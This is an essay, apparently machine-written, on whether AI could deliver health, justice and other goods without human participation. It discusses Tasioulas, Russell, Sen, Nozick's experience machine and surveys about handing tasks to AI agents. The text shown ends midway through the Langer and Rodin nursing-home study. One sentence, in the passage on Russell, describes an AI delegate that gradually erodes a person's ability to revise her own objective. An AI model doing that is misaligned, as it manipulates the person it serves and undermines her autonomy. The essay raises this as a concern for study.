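# Can AI deliver health, justice, education and equality without human participation?

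## The claim and why it is hard to test

Much of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) is about what it can do, such as whether it can diagnose a disease, mark an essay or decide a compensation claim. A separate debate, mostly among philosophers and economists, is about what people would still lack if AI did all of this perfectly without them. One view is that they would lack nothing, because health, justice, education and equality are results, and it does not matter who or what produces them. The other view is that people's own activity is part of at least some of these goods, as playing is part of a football match, so those goods would be incomplete if people took no part, even if AI's results were perfect.

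The answer may differ from one good to another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) contrasts cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient wants the most accurate diagnosis, and Tasioulas thinks it largely doesn't matter whether a doctor or a machine produces it. He thinks a robot judge might pass sentences with less bias and less random variation than human judges do, but that sentencing would lose the reciprocity among fellow citizens that he considers central to the rule of law. He doubts that a machine-learning system, even a transparent one, could explain a prison sentence to a defendant in terms the defendant could grasp as reasons for it. The machine also cannot share in human solidarity, and nobody can hold it accountable as they can a judge.

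Tasioulas offers the contrast as an intuition, and it needs some care. A defendant may sit silent through an entire human trial, so the robot judge removes the activity of fellow citizens judging one another more than any activity by the defendant. Whether the person who benefits or the people around them must take part will matter in several later cases.

### What the claim says

Participation, in what follows, means people's own activity in pursuing a good, as patients, litigants, students, citizens or workers, as opposed to receiving the result. The claim at issue is that, for a given good, an AI acting for people could bring about as much of it as is possible while they do nothing. A little notation makes this exact. Let V(r, p) stand for how much of the good exists when the result is r and people's participation is p, with p = 0 when they do nothing. The claim is then

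max V(r, 0) = max V(r, p),

where the left side ranges over every result an AI could reach alone and the right side over every possible combination of result and participation.

The claim is about what is possible in principle, so the errors of present systems do not refute it. It applies to each good separately, so someone may accept it for diagnosis and reject it for sentencing. Rejecting it means holding only that the left side is smaller than the right, so that an AI acting alone falls short of the best conceivable state of affairs. The shortfall may be very small, and the AI may still do far better than anything people manage for themselves.

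### What a person who only receives would have

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person, as distinct from what is morally good or beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard practice of dividing theories of well-being into three families, which disagree about how well off a passive recipient is.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version only the duration and intensity of the feelings count, so a person who lies still through ten contented hours has as much as one who earns ten equally contented hours by building a wall. Tasioulas's example of well-being without activity is a government that puts a happiness drug into the water supply. Few hedonists would recommend it. People who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, and absorbing activities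 may be its most reliable source. But a source is replaceable, and if an AI found a better one the activity could go. John Stuart Mill's version, on which some pleasures are better in kind than others, lets a little activity back in, since nobody has the pleasure of reading Shakespeare without reading him or seeming to. (Robert Nozick built his experience machine, a thought experiment about a simulated life, on that "seeming to".)

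Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Economists adopted this view because feelings are hard to measure and even harder to compare, whereas choices reveal preferences, which can be measured in money. Whether AI could satisfy people's desires without their participation depends on what they want. It could supply clean water to someone who wants it, but it could not satisfy someone's desire to write a novel by producing one in her name. Most desire theorists count only informed desires, because of cases like the encyclopedia's example of an orphan monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood and chooses to stay because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. People whom AI had looked after from birth might also choose to continue that life because they could not conceive of another.

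According to objective-list theories, several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Whether AI could provide these goods without human participation therefore depends on what is on the list. An AI might fully supply health and security, but it cannot supply an achievement, because an achievement is something a person brings about. Nor can it supply autonomy, if the list includes living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. Critics find such lists elitist. Some defenders reply with a hybrid view, on which an item benefits people only if they also want or enjoy it. This view is awkward for advocates of participation, because it implies that a citizen who finds jury service tedious and sees no point in it gains nothing from serving.

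People also disagree about whether justice and equality matter only because of how they affect people's well-being. Welfarists think so, because they hold that well-being is the only value. Others think a trial can be unjust even if everybody is as well off as before. On their view, even a convincing theory of well-being would not settle whether an AI can deliver justice to people who take no part.

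### Tasioulas and Russell on maximising preferences

Tasioulas criticises desire theory in its most practical form, the view that the right act is whatever maximises the fulfilment of human preferences. He says this is a default ethics among AI scientists, economists and officials, and he takes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* as its epitome. He raises old objections that he considers fatal. If preferences simply add up, a large enough Roman crowd's desire to watch lions eat a few Christians outweighs the Christians' own preferences. Preferences may also be racist or sexist, rest on false information, or reflect people's psychological adjustment to oppression. He argues that ethics includes reflection on what to prefer, so preferences cannot be the final standard of what is right.

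In place of this view, Tasioulas proposes an ethics with three commitments. The first is pluralism, the view that well-being has many elements, including achievement, understanding, friendship and play, that morality has several more, and that there may be no common scale for trading them off. The second is a concern for procedures as well as outcomes, which the example of the robot judge illustrates. The third is participation. Following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, Tasioulas holds that successful engagement in valuable pursuits is central to well-being. He therefore doubts that a universal basic income, which people receive passively, could make up for the loss of work unless art, friendship, play or religion gave most of those who lost their jobs the same fulfilment. He also values voting and public argument partly because they affirm that citizens are free and equal members of the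 community, whether or not they improve decisions.

The best reason for the preference view is that we do not fully know what people value. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, gives the machine three principles: its only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it begins uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. He proposes these because people cannot necessarily put their values into words. Russell (2022) explains in *If We Succeed* that AI systems are usually built with a fixed objective, which designers find very hard to specify completely and correctly. Any list of goods by Tasioulas or anyone else would probably omit something. Deference to preferences also keeps the makers of AI from imposing their own idea of a good life on people who do not share it. The view also leaves room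 for participation, because if parents would rather teach their own children to read, a machine that serves preferences has to let them.

Stated this way, Russell's principles are a design rule for machines that do not know what people value, whereas Tasioulas's lions are an objection to a theory of what makes acts right. One could accept everything Tasioulas says about the lions and still build the machine in Russell's way, because there is no better source of information about what people value. One weakness of the design rule is that the machine can alter the preferences it serves. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an AI delegate that acts on a person's stated objective while gradually reducing her ability to revise it. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) argues that economists can treat autonomy as one more thing people want, as long as their preferences are stable,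 informed and free of manipulation. But autonomy is also a condition under which people form preferences, so a calculation that takes those preferences as given will miss damage to the way they were formed.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that AI systems protect people's power to bring about whatever conditions they might come to want, rather than guess at their goals. This keeps open the option of taking part, but whether a good such as health or justice requires anyone to do so depends on what participation is for.

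### Four roles that participation can play

Participation has an *instrumental* role when it improves the result. A patient who tells the doctor where it hurts helps the doctor find the cause. The economist Amartya Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, gives a much larger example. No substantial famine, he reports, has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because governments that face elections and critical newspapers act in time. In China, which had neither, nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61 while faulty policies stood uncorrected for three years. Better AI could remove this role. A scanner that finds the cause unaided makes the patient's description unnecessary, and an administrator that noticed every food shortage and always acted on it would not need voters to press it. (A good deal hangs on that "always", since elections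 exist partly to deal with rulers who stop caring.)

Participation is *developmental* when it changes the person who takes part, as piano practice does. AI can improve the practice and can make the skill less useful, but no current method lets it give the skill to someone who doesn't practice. Participation of this kind matters only for the change it produces, so a technology that produced the same change without practice would make practice unnecessary.

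Participation is *constitutive* when it is part of the good itself. If a friend sends a machine to spend the evening with you, your friend has not spent the evening with you, however good the conversation. Sen holds that political participation has this kind of value, which he calls intrinsic, and that exclusion from the political life of one's community is itself a major deprivation. Better AI cannot replace constitutive participation, because the need for it does not depend on how well the machine performs. For the same reason, nobody can show that participation is constitutive by pointing to a machine's mistakes.

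The remaining role of participation is *target-setting*, or deciding what counts as success. Four friends planning a holiday together seldom start with a complete ranking of destinations to give a travel agent. They find out what sort of holiday they want by talking about it. Sen writes of the "constructive" importance of democracy, and argues that people need public discussion even to work out the idea of an economic need. He credits public debate among the highly literate population of the Indian state of Kerala with the emergence of the idea that a happy modern family is a small one. By 1999 the fertility rate there had fallen to 1.7 without coercion, below China's 1.9. An AI that had earlier tried to satisfy Keralan families' preferences about children would have been serving preferences that people later revised. Perhaps a good enough AI could predict where such a discussion would end.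 That would make participation unnecessary for target-setting only if there is an answer to predict before people have worked it out, and if a conclusion they would have reached has the same standing as one they did reach.

A single activity can play all of these roles. Jurors may improve a verdict, learn something about the law, give the accused a judgment by equals, and help settle what counts as "reasonable" behaviour. Evidence that juries don't make verdicts more accurate would remove only the first of these reasons for having them.

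In *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (2026), the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and his Harvard colleague Jonathan Teubner use a similar distinction to warn that many of AI's potential benefits are instrumental, while many of its potential threats concern things intrinsic to human flourishing. They name reason, creativity, relationships, meaning and joy as things that people cannot "outsource" without giving up on a good life. Someone who has a machine write a poem has not done what the amateur poet does, even if the machine's poem is better. They also expect that students who routinely generate their essays will write less well, and that even failed attempts at art build patience and fortitude.

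The warning is persuasive about poetry and friendship, but less so as a general contrast between benefits and threats. VanderWeele and Teubner count health and happiness among the ends of life, and they list robotic surgery among the uses of AI with little or no downside. A surgical robot is a means, but the health it can give a patient is an end in their own sense. AI's benefits and the things it threatens therefore both include things worth having for themselves, and someone has to weigh them.

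### Outcomes with and without their history

Part of the disagreement is about what an "outcome" includes. Sen (2000), in *Development as Freedom*, separates "culmination outcomes", which are final results regardless of how they came about, from "comprehensive outcomes", which include the process. He asks the reader to imagine a dictator who makes every decision about production and allocation, with the result that each person makes the same goods, earns the same income and buys the same things as in a free market. The culmination outcomes are identical, but a worker may have very good reason to prefer the market, where she chose her job, to the dictatorship, where she was ordered to do it. She loses something under the dictatorship even if she doesn't mind. Sen says that a person without political freedom is deprived even if she has no immediate interest in speaking or taking part.

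Defenders of the claim usually have culmination outcomes in mind, while critics are thinking of comprehensive ones, so they can agree on every fact about a case and still disagree about whether the AI has delivered the good. Sen's example does not prove the critics right, however, because the dictator takes away choice, which is different from activity. If the worker freely hires an AI to run her affairs and can dismiss it at any time, she gives up much of her activity but none of the freedom that Sen describes.

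A formal model in *Beneficent Intelligence*, by two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, London and Heidari (2023), helps distinguish these cases. Building on Sen's work, they represent what a person actually is and does by a list of "functionings", b, and her freedom by the set Q of all the lists she could have had. Under the dictator, b stays the same and Q shrinks to a single entry. Under the freely hired AI, Q may stay as large or grow, while b contains fewer things that she does herself. London and Heidari require AI assistance to enable people to advance plans of their own. They also object to reducing a whole life to one utility score, because the score assumes that every part of a life can be traded against every other. Neither the requirement nor the objection settles how much a person must do for herself, which the claim about participation leaves in dispute.

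### Matched comparisons and their limits

Sen's dictator is an example of an outcome-matched comparison, a study or thought experiment that keeps the result (r) the same and varies only whether people took part (p). If people fare worse or object when only their participation has changed, the quality of the result cannot explain why.

Historical events sometimes come close to providing a test. After the abolition of slavery in the United States, many planters tried to rebuild their work gangs with wages. Sen quotes the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, who report that planters offered freed people more than double the incomes they had received as slaves. The attempts generally failed. Money does not explain the refusal, but income was only one of the results at stake, since a worker who stayed away from the gang also escaped its pace and discipline. Outcomes are rarely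 equal in real cases. Students who write their own essays spend more hours on the subject than students who do not, and a patient treated by a human doctor may get a longer conversation along with the same prescription. Even when a researcher matches the outcomes she measures, the difference may lie in something she did not measure.

*People adapt to what they have.* The orphan monk prefers the monastery, and Tasioulas's oppressed people have limited their wishes to fit their circumstances. Adaptation can bias people for or against machines. People who have known only human judges may reject a machine judge because it is unfamiliar, while people who grew up with machine judges may see nothing wrong with them because they have known nothing else. Asking people again after ten years of use reduces the effect of novelty but increases the effect of habit. A researcher can vary the length of exposure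 and measure how preferences change, but the change alone does not show whether the earlier or later answer was better informed.

Even if outcomes were equal and preferences settled, we still wouldn't know whether participation is valuable, because *valuing something does not make it valuable*. The Roman crowd valued the spectacle. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns, and philosophers still disagree about whether the counting is good for her. The claim that participation is part of a good such as health or education is a hard-to-test value claim, a claim about what is worth having that no observation settles by itself. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous essayist Bentham's Bulldog likewise says that answers in philosophy are generally unverifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia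 of Philosophy notes that every theory of well-being, even one that draws on empirical evidence, ultimately rests on reflective judgement. Evidence can still rule out some arguments for participation. If someone says that people must take part in their own care because they otherwise recover more slowly, a trial can show that this is false, and the case for participation then has to rest on something else.

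An example with invented numbers shows how much a preference can support the argument. Suppose two parties dispute 10,000 euros and one of them is in the right. An AI court finds for that party in 95 of 100 cases and a human court in 88. Litigants know these figures and still choose the human court.

For a litigant who is certain that she is in the right, choosing the human court raises her chance of losing from 5 to 12 per cent. That costs her an average of 700 euros, which is 7 per cent of 10,000. If she is indifferent to risk, something about the human court is worth at least that much to her. If she switches to the AI court once it is right in 99 cases out of 100, it is worth no more than 1,100 euros. Her opponent, who knows that he is in the wrong, may choose the human court simply because it errs more often, which raises his chance of winning from 5 to 12 per cent. A litigant who has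 no idea which side is right loses no money on average by choosing a human judge. She wins half the time in either court, because a more accurate court helps her if she is right and hurts her equally if she is wrong. In general, the AI court changes a litigant's chance of winning by 7 × (2q − 1) percentage points, where q is the probability that she is in the right. A survey in which most litigants chose human judges would therefore show little about how much they value a human judge unless the researchers also knew how sure the litigants were of their cases.

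Suppose the researchers find this out, and people who are certain that they are in the right still pay the 700 euros. These litigants value something in the human court. It may be familiarity, or it may be a hearing from a fellow citizen who could one day be in their position, which Tasioulas would count as part of justice and some legal scholars defend as a right to a human decision. If the preference faded in a generation that grew up with AI courts, the figures would fit both the view that people had overcome a prejudice and the view that they had forgotten what a court is for.

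The figure of 95 in 100 is also meaningful only if somebody has already settled which decisions are right. That is not a problem when the dispute is over a forged signature. When the question is whether a landlord behaved reasonably, courts partly work out the standard as they apply it, and a score against the existing standard doesn't measure that part of their job. Someone who is convinced that a human hearing is part of justice still has to decide whether to accept seven more wrong judgments in every hundred to keep it.

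## Machines that live or act for us: Nozick's thought experiments and the surveys

A researcher who compares a human court with an AI court can never be sure that she has matched their results, but in a thought experiment she can stipulate that they are the same. In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines three machines and stipulates that the last one produces the same results its user would have produced. He was not writing about AI, but that machine is a good model of an AI that acts for people.

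### Three machines

The experience machine gives its user any experience she wants. Neuropsychologists stimulate her brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and in the tank she believes they are really happening. Everyone else may plug in too, so nobody outside needs her. Nozick expects us to refuse because we want to write the novel ourselves, not just feel as if we were writing it. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Finally, we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

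Perhaps the only problem with the experience machine is what its user becomes. Nozick therefore adds a transformation machine, which turns her into whatever sort of person she would like to be, as long as she is still herself. She could make herself brave and witty before she enters the tank. Nozick is sure that nobody would do this either, so something is still missing even when a person has the right experiences and the right character. One thing missing is any effect on the world, since she can't rescue anyone from inside the tank, however brave she is.

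The result machine fills that gap by producing in the world any result its user would have produced and adding her contribution to any joint activity. If she would have spent thirty years as a village doctor, the machine cures the same patients. If she would have helped four neighbours push a car out of a ditch, it supplies her share of the push. With all three machines, she has the experiences, the character and the results. Nozick finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about the machines. He suggests that perhaps we want to live ("an active verb") in contact with reality, which no machine can do for us.

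The result machine resembles AI much more than the tank does. An AI that runs a clinic takes over only the work people would have done. It leaves them in the real world, with true beliefs about it, and its patients really recover. In the notation of the previous section, the result machine keeps r at whatever the person would have achieved and sets p to zero, which makes it an outcome-matched comparison.

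An AI might also do better than the person would have done. If it would save eleven patients whom the village doctor would have lost, she might refuse the result machine and still hand her practice to the AI, without thinking her own work worthless. The result machine's effects depend on what its user would have done, so her judgement still shapes the world even when she does nothing. But an AI could run the clinic according to somebody else's idea of good medicine.

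### From refusing the machine to the value of doing

The argument from refusal to the value of doing starts from the premise that most people would refuse to plug in for life, even though the machine offers better experiences. Something besides experience therefore matters to them, and part of it is doing things. The final step is that the best explanation of why doing matters to so many people is that it really is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recommends this kind of inference to the best explanation, because strictly deducing what is valuable from what people value would be invalid.

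Philosophers have mostly used a shorter argument, aimed at hedonism. As Bramble (2016) reconstructs it in *The Experience Machine*, hedonism implies that plugging in would be best for a person, but it would not be, so hedonism is false. The argument has no premise about what people would choose. Imagining the choice only helps the reader see that the life in the tank is not the best life. Feldman (2011), in *What We Learn from the Experience Machine*, compares Nozick's passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it. According to Bramble, Feldman thinks Nozick was making a psychological claim about what we value. But in *The Examined Life* (1989) Nozick wrote that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", which supports Bramble's reading.

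Even if this argument refutes hedonism, it doesn't show that activity matters. The woman in the tank is inactive, but she is also mistaken about nearly everything and cut off from everyone she knows, and any of these could make her life worse. In his 1989 book, Nozick describes a man who takes pride in his artistic accomplishments, but whose critics and friends only pretend to admire them, whose partner has secret affairs and whose children detest him. He is as active as anybody, so if his life goes badly, it is because so much of what he believes about it is false. People who refuse the experience machine may therefore be objecting to deception or loneliness, and may care little about activity. Refusing the result machine would be better evidence that people value activity, but the surveys that philosophers have run are about the tank.

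### How hedonists explain the refusal

Hedonists reply that people may refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality or of actually doing things. They may fear that it will break down or that the people who run it will turn evil, dislike the thought of wires in their skull, feel that they owe it to their families to stay, or prefer the life they are used to. Bramble responds to most of these points by asking people whether plugging in would be best for someone, perhaps a stranger, if the machine never failed, instead of asking whether they would choose to plug in. He thinks most people would still say no, but accepts that fear and disgust might affect this judgement as well.

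Other hedonists try to explain the judgement itself. Matthew Silverstein argues that our intuitions about well-being follow our desires, and that desires grow stronger when they tend to make us happy. Wanting to stay in touch with the real world usually makes people happier, so they come to desire it strongly, and then to have the intuition that reality is good in itself. Roger Crisp offers an evolutionary explanation. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who felt that accomplishment mattered in itself would have been better hunters, rewarded by their fellows with food and status. If Crisp is right, we would feel that accomplishment matters in itself whether or not it does.

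Bramble asks which of our intuitions about well-being would survive explanations of this kind. The question is hard for hedonists, since evolution explains at least as easily why we think pleasure is good. Bramble also offers himself as a counterexample, because he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best but doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake.

Feldman has proposed a version of hedonism on which a pleasure adds more to a person's well-being when she takes it in something true. Most of the pleasures of the tank are then worth less than they seem, which is much of what Nozick wants to show. But the view gives little reason to reject the result machine. A doctor who stays at home and enjoys the fact that her patients are well is enjoying something true. She would be enjoying something false only if she took pleasure in having cured them herself.

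### Would people leave a machine they were already in?

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, put Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. He also asked for their reasons, and found that about a third of those who refused the machine had ignored one of the stipulations, for instance by worrying that it would malfunction. Some disliked the idea of coming out every two years.

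If people refuse because they value reality, they should also want to leave a machine that they are already in. De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* by reversing the scenario. He asked undergraduates who had not studied philosophy to imagine an official telling them that their whole life so far had been a simulation and that someone had connected them by mistake. They could stay, and the official would remove their memory of the conversation, or they could return to their real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent chose reality when they were told nothing about their real life, 13 per cent when it was life in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

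De Brigard attributes these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. It would make people want to stay where they already are, whether in reality or in a machine. The Monaco result is his best evidence. Life in Monaco is real and presumably very pleasant, so it is hard to see why half the students would turn it down if they cared only about reality and pleasure.

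However, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that each version went to only 24 students, so each student accounted for about four percentage points. In a group that size, a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure of about 31 to 69 per cent. The experiment also shifted the bias towards the machine rather than removing it, because the machine was the status quo for these students.

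Weijers's own scenario tries to remove it. A stranger, Boris, has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently. Students had to judge which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and society and assuming that the machine always works. About 55 per cent of roughly 80 students chose the machine. This result counts against Bramble's expectation that people would judge plugging in to be worse even for a stranger.

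Status quo bias explains only part of the rise from the 16 per cent who accepted Nozick's machine. In an earlier run, Weijers compared the Boris story, in which Boris has already lived in both worlds, with a version in which a stranger is offered a place in a machine. The machine was chosen in 60 per cent of 124 answers to the Boris story and 48 per cent of 93 answers to the other version, a difference of 12 points. The rest of the rise probably comes from choosing for a stranger and from a description that gives people less to worry about.

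The Boris story also makes the machine far more enjoyable than reality, so someone may think that reality is good for Boris and still send him to the machine for the pleasure. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

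The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because participants had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that people who thought so should have split about evenly between the boxes, and that only one of the 73 mentioned this view when explaining the choice. His reply seems to show that most of these people gave reality some weight, but not how much. If choosing reality means giving up nothing, even a person who thinks there is a small chance that it matters should choose it.

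Taken together, the results look like a demand curve. About 90 per cent choose reality when it costs no pleasure, 45 per cent when the machine is much more enjoyable, and 13 per cent when reality is a prison. The samples and stories differ, so the curve is rough, but it is what one would expect of people who value both reality and pleasure. The half who turned down Monaco do not fit it, and here De Brigard's explanation still has work to do. (In a 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, he adds aversion to risk.)

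But wanting to keep the life one has may not be a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that whoever leaves the machine loses everyone she knows. Weijers tested how much this matters to American adults recruited online. In his version of Nozick's scenario, the machine offers enhanced copies of the user's favourite people, and 42 per cent of 140 respondents thought that accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent of them would accept. Much of the attachment to reality therefore seems to be attachment to the people in it. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) leaves open whether this is a bias, but preferring one's sister to an enhanced copy of her is hardly a mistake.

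In a variant that more directly tests whether people care about doing things, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences but leaves its user in the ordinary world, where she can carry on acting. Acceptance rose from 29 per cent for the machine to 53 per cent for the pill. This may be because people dislike the tank for stopping them from doing things, or because they are used to pills and not to tanks.

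### Kraut and the concert in the tank

The philosopher Richard Kraut doubts that a life of doing is better than a life of rich experience. In *Oysters and Experience Machines*, Kraut (2017) holds that everything that makes a life go well is some kind of experience, but he rejects hedonism because pleasure is only one of the things that make an experience good. He imagines a three-year-old who uses the machine to taste chocolate cake without interruption, year after year. He thinks her life goes badly because her experience is so narrow, not because it is an illusion, since a child who did nothing but eat real cake would be just as badly off.

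Kraut then imagines a man in the machine who seems to be hearing Bach's sonatas for solo violin in a small hall with perfect acoustics. There is no hall and no violinist, but Kraut thinks the experience is worth as much to the man as the real concert would be. People who love novels are in a similar position outside the machine. They sit alone, change nothing, and spend their time on characters who never existed. If Nozick's argument implies that these readers are wasting their lives, Kraut says, something must be wrong with the argument.

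If Kraut is right, people could leave hospitals and courts to AI and spend their lives on music and books without being any worse off. But his examples involve more activity than they seem to. The novel reader he describes wonders whether to accept the author's point of view and is surprised by the book's ideas. She does all this herself, and an AI that read the novel for her would give her none of it. So Kraut's theory also requires a person's own activity, though that activity is mental and need not change anything in the world.

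Kraut admits that he has not dealt with false friends who betray us behind our backs, which is where the theory is least attractive. If it fails, he has a weaker position, that even if some goods are not experiences, no amount of them is worth as much as enough good experience. On that view, doing things might matter for its own sake and still give people little reason to turn down an AI's help, as long as the AI left them with a rich inner life.

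### What people would hand over to an AI agent

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) studied a much less exotic kind of machine, the AI agent, which they defined as a program that can make decisions and take actions to reach a user's goals. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and showed every respondent one randomly chosen task from each area, which produced 2,601 answers. Their main question was how much of the task the respondent would want an AI to do if it "could do this task for you completely".

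Respondents wanted AI to do the entire task in 15 per cent of cases and none of it in 16 per cent. They chose "a little" in 18 per cent, "a moderate amount" in 26 per cent and "a lot" in 26 per cent. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), travel scored highest at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37, and mental health and emotional support scored lowest at 1.51. The travel tasks were chores such as booking flights, chasing lost luggage and making packing lists, rather than the trip itself. The mental-health tasks included keeping a journal to gain insight into oneself, which is hard to hand over without defeating the purpose. But people also trusted AI least in this area, and it was one of the two where they worried most about privacy, so the low score has several possible explanations.

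The researchers also asked how much people would worry that life would become "less exciting or fulfilling" if an AI could fully perform the task. More worried respondents wanted less automation, even after the researchers adjusted for trust, privacy, expected savings and other factors. Each step up the five-point worry scale went with a fall of 0.077 points on the automation scale, so the most worried people wanted about 0.3 points less automation than those who were not worried at all. In a second model, each step multiplied the odds of a higher automation rating by 0.80.

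Trust had a much larger effect. Each step on the trust scale went with a rise of 0.47 points, or about 1.9 points between no trust and complete trust. Respondents evidently considered the quality of the result when they answered. This makes the survey a poor test of the result machine, because it never told them that the AI would do as well as they would. The association with fulfilment doesn't establish a cause. Someone who dislikes the idea of AI writing her stories may report more worry and less desire to automate, without the worry causing the preference.

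Respondents who wanted at least some automation were also asked to describe how the AI should work. Of the usable answers, 66 per cent asked for help or collaboration, 48 per cent asked the AI to do the task itself, and a quarter asked for both. One person wanted the AI to find times for an appointment but to ask before confirming any of them. The person would still make the decision, but the AI would do most of the work. This suggests that, for many chores, people care more about keeping control than about doing the task themselves.

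### Why stated preferences are weak evidence

The answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. The share of people who favour the experience machine ranges from 16 per cent with Nozick's own wording to 68 per cent when family and friends have already plugged in, though both versions offer a choice between reality and a pleasant simulation. Löhr (2018), in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others had ignored a stipulation or imagined something that was not in the story.

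Respondents also face no consequences for their hypothetical answers. Wheeler and colleagues warn that people may change their minds once they have experienced a working agent's mistakes and benefits. Smith argues that people filling in a questionnaire cannot adopt the state of mind of someone who really has to make such a choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that calm people may judge better. That may be true when the question is whether life in the tank would be good, but it is a less convincing reason to trust their answers as forecasts of what people will hand over to AI.

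Even a large and honest majority may be weak evidence that people care about more than how their lives feel, if people who cared only about that would have given the same answer. Suppose that fear and habit alone would lead 80 per cent of such people to refuse the tank. A refusal rate of 84 per cent would then be weak evidence that people cared about anything else. Rowland's 90 per cent is more informative, because people who cared only about happiness had no particular reason to prefer the real life to the simulated one. But it shows only what people value, and percentages don't measure how strongly anyone holds a view.

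A survey about the result machine would avoid some of these problems. It could ask people whether they would rather write a letter to a grieving friend themselves or have an AI write it, if the letter would be the same word for word. A preference for writing it themselves couldn't be explained by distrust of the AI's prose or horror at floating in a tank. Many people would probably prefer to write it themselves, some of them for the friend's sake, because she would want the letter to come from them.

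## Health: nursing-home residents given responsibility, and AI care without a doctor

Health looks like the easiest good for an AI to deliver to people who do nothing, because most patients put up with treatment in order to get well. Someone who insists on writing to a grieving friend herself may still be glad to sleep through her own operation. How much of health an AI could deliver depends on what health is, and the main definitions differ greatly in how much the patient must do.

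### What health is

The American philosopher Christopher Boorse, in his 1977 article *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, defined health as normal biological functioning. A person is healthy if each part of her body contributes to survival and reproduction at least as much as is typical for her age and sex. A pancreas that makes too little insulin is diseased even if the person feels fine. On this definition, it doesn't matter what the patient does. A surgeon can repair a heart valve while the patient is unconscious, and an AI that found and treated every disease early could make passive patients almost as healthy as human bodies can be, though their muscles and bones would weaken without exercise. Boorse meant his definition to be free of values, so it leaves open how much health matters.

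The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt, in *On the Nature of Health* (1987), defined health as the ability to reach one's vital goals in ordinary circumstances. Vital goals are those a person must reach to be at least minimally happy in the long run, so a stiff finger may damage a violinist's health more than a lawyer's. An AI could still do most of what is needed to make people healthy in this sense, because an operation can restore an ability and a person can have an ability without using it. But some abilities return only through practice, such as walking after a stroke. It is also unclear which abilities count as the patient's own. If a robot fetches everything for a woman who can't stand, whether she is healthier depends on whether robots have become part of ordinary circumstances, as glasses already have.

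In *How should we define health?* (2011), the Dutch doctor Machteld Huber and colleagues proposed that health is the ability to adapt and to manage oneself in the face of social, physical and emotional challenges. They offered this in place of the World Health Organization's 1948 definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. By the 1948 standard almost everyone is unhealthy almost all the time, including people who live well with a chronic disease. On Huber and colleagues' definition, participation is part of health itself, because people can't manage themselves by having a machine do it.

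Insulin pumps are a problem for this view. A woman with type 1 diabetes who measures her blood sugar and injects herself several times a day manages her disease well. If she gets a pump that measures her blood sugar and adjusts the dose automatically, she does less, but few people would say that her health has got worse. Huber's defenders can reply that she can still inject herself. But after twenty years with the pump she may have lost that ability and still be in better health than before. Much of what patients do to manage a disease seems to be work they do for the sake of their health, and a machine can take it over. Adapting to life with diabetes is different, because she has to do that herself.

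Definitions alone won't settle the dispute, because anyone can write one that includes the patient's activity or leaves it out. But researchers can test whether people who take part in running their own lives stay healthier in Boorse's narrower sense.

### Two floors of a nursing home

In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested whether old people in institutions decline partly because they have nothing to decide. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, they chose two floors of a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, because the residents were similar, and randomly assigned each floor a treatment.

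At a meeting on the fourth floor, the home's administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves and should decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time. They could choose a plant to look after and pick which of two evenings to watch a film. At the second-floor meeting, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for residents. These residents also got plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff chose which evening the residents saw the film.

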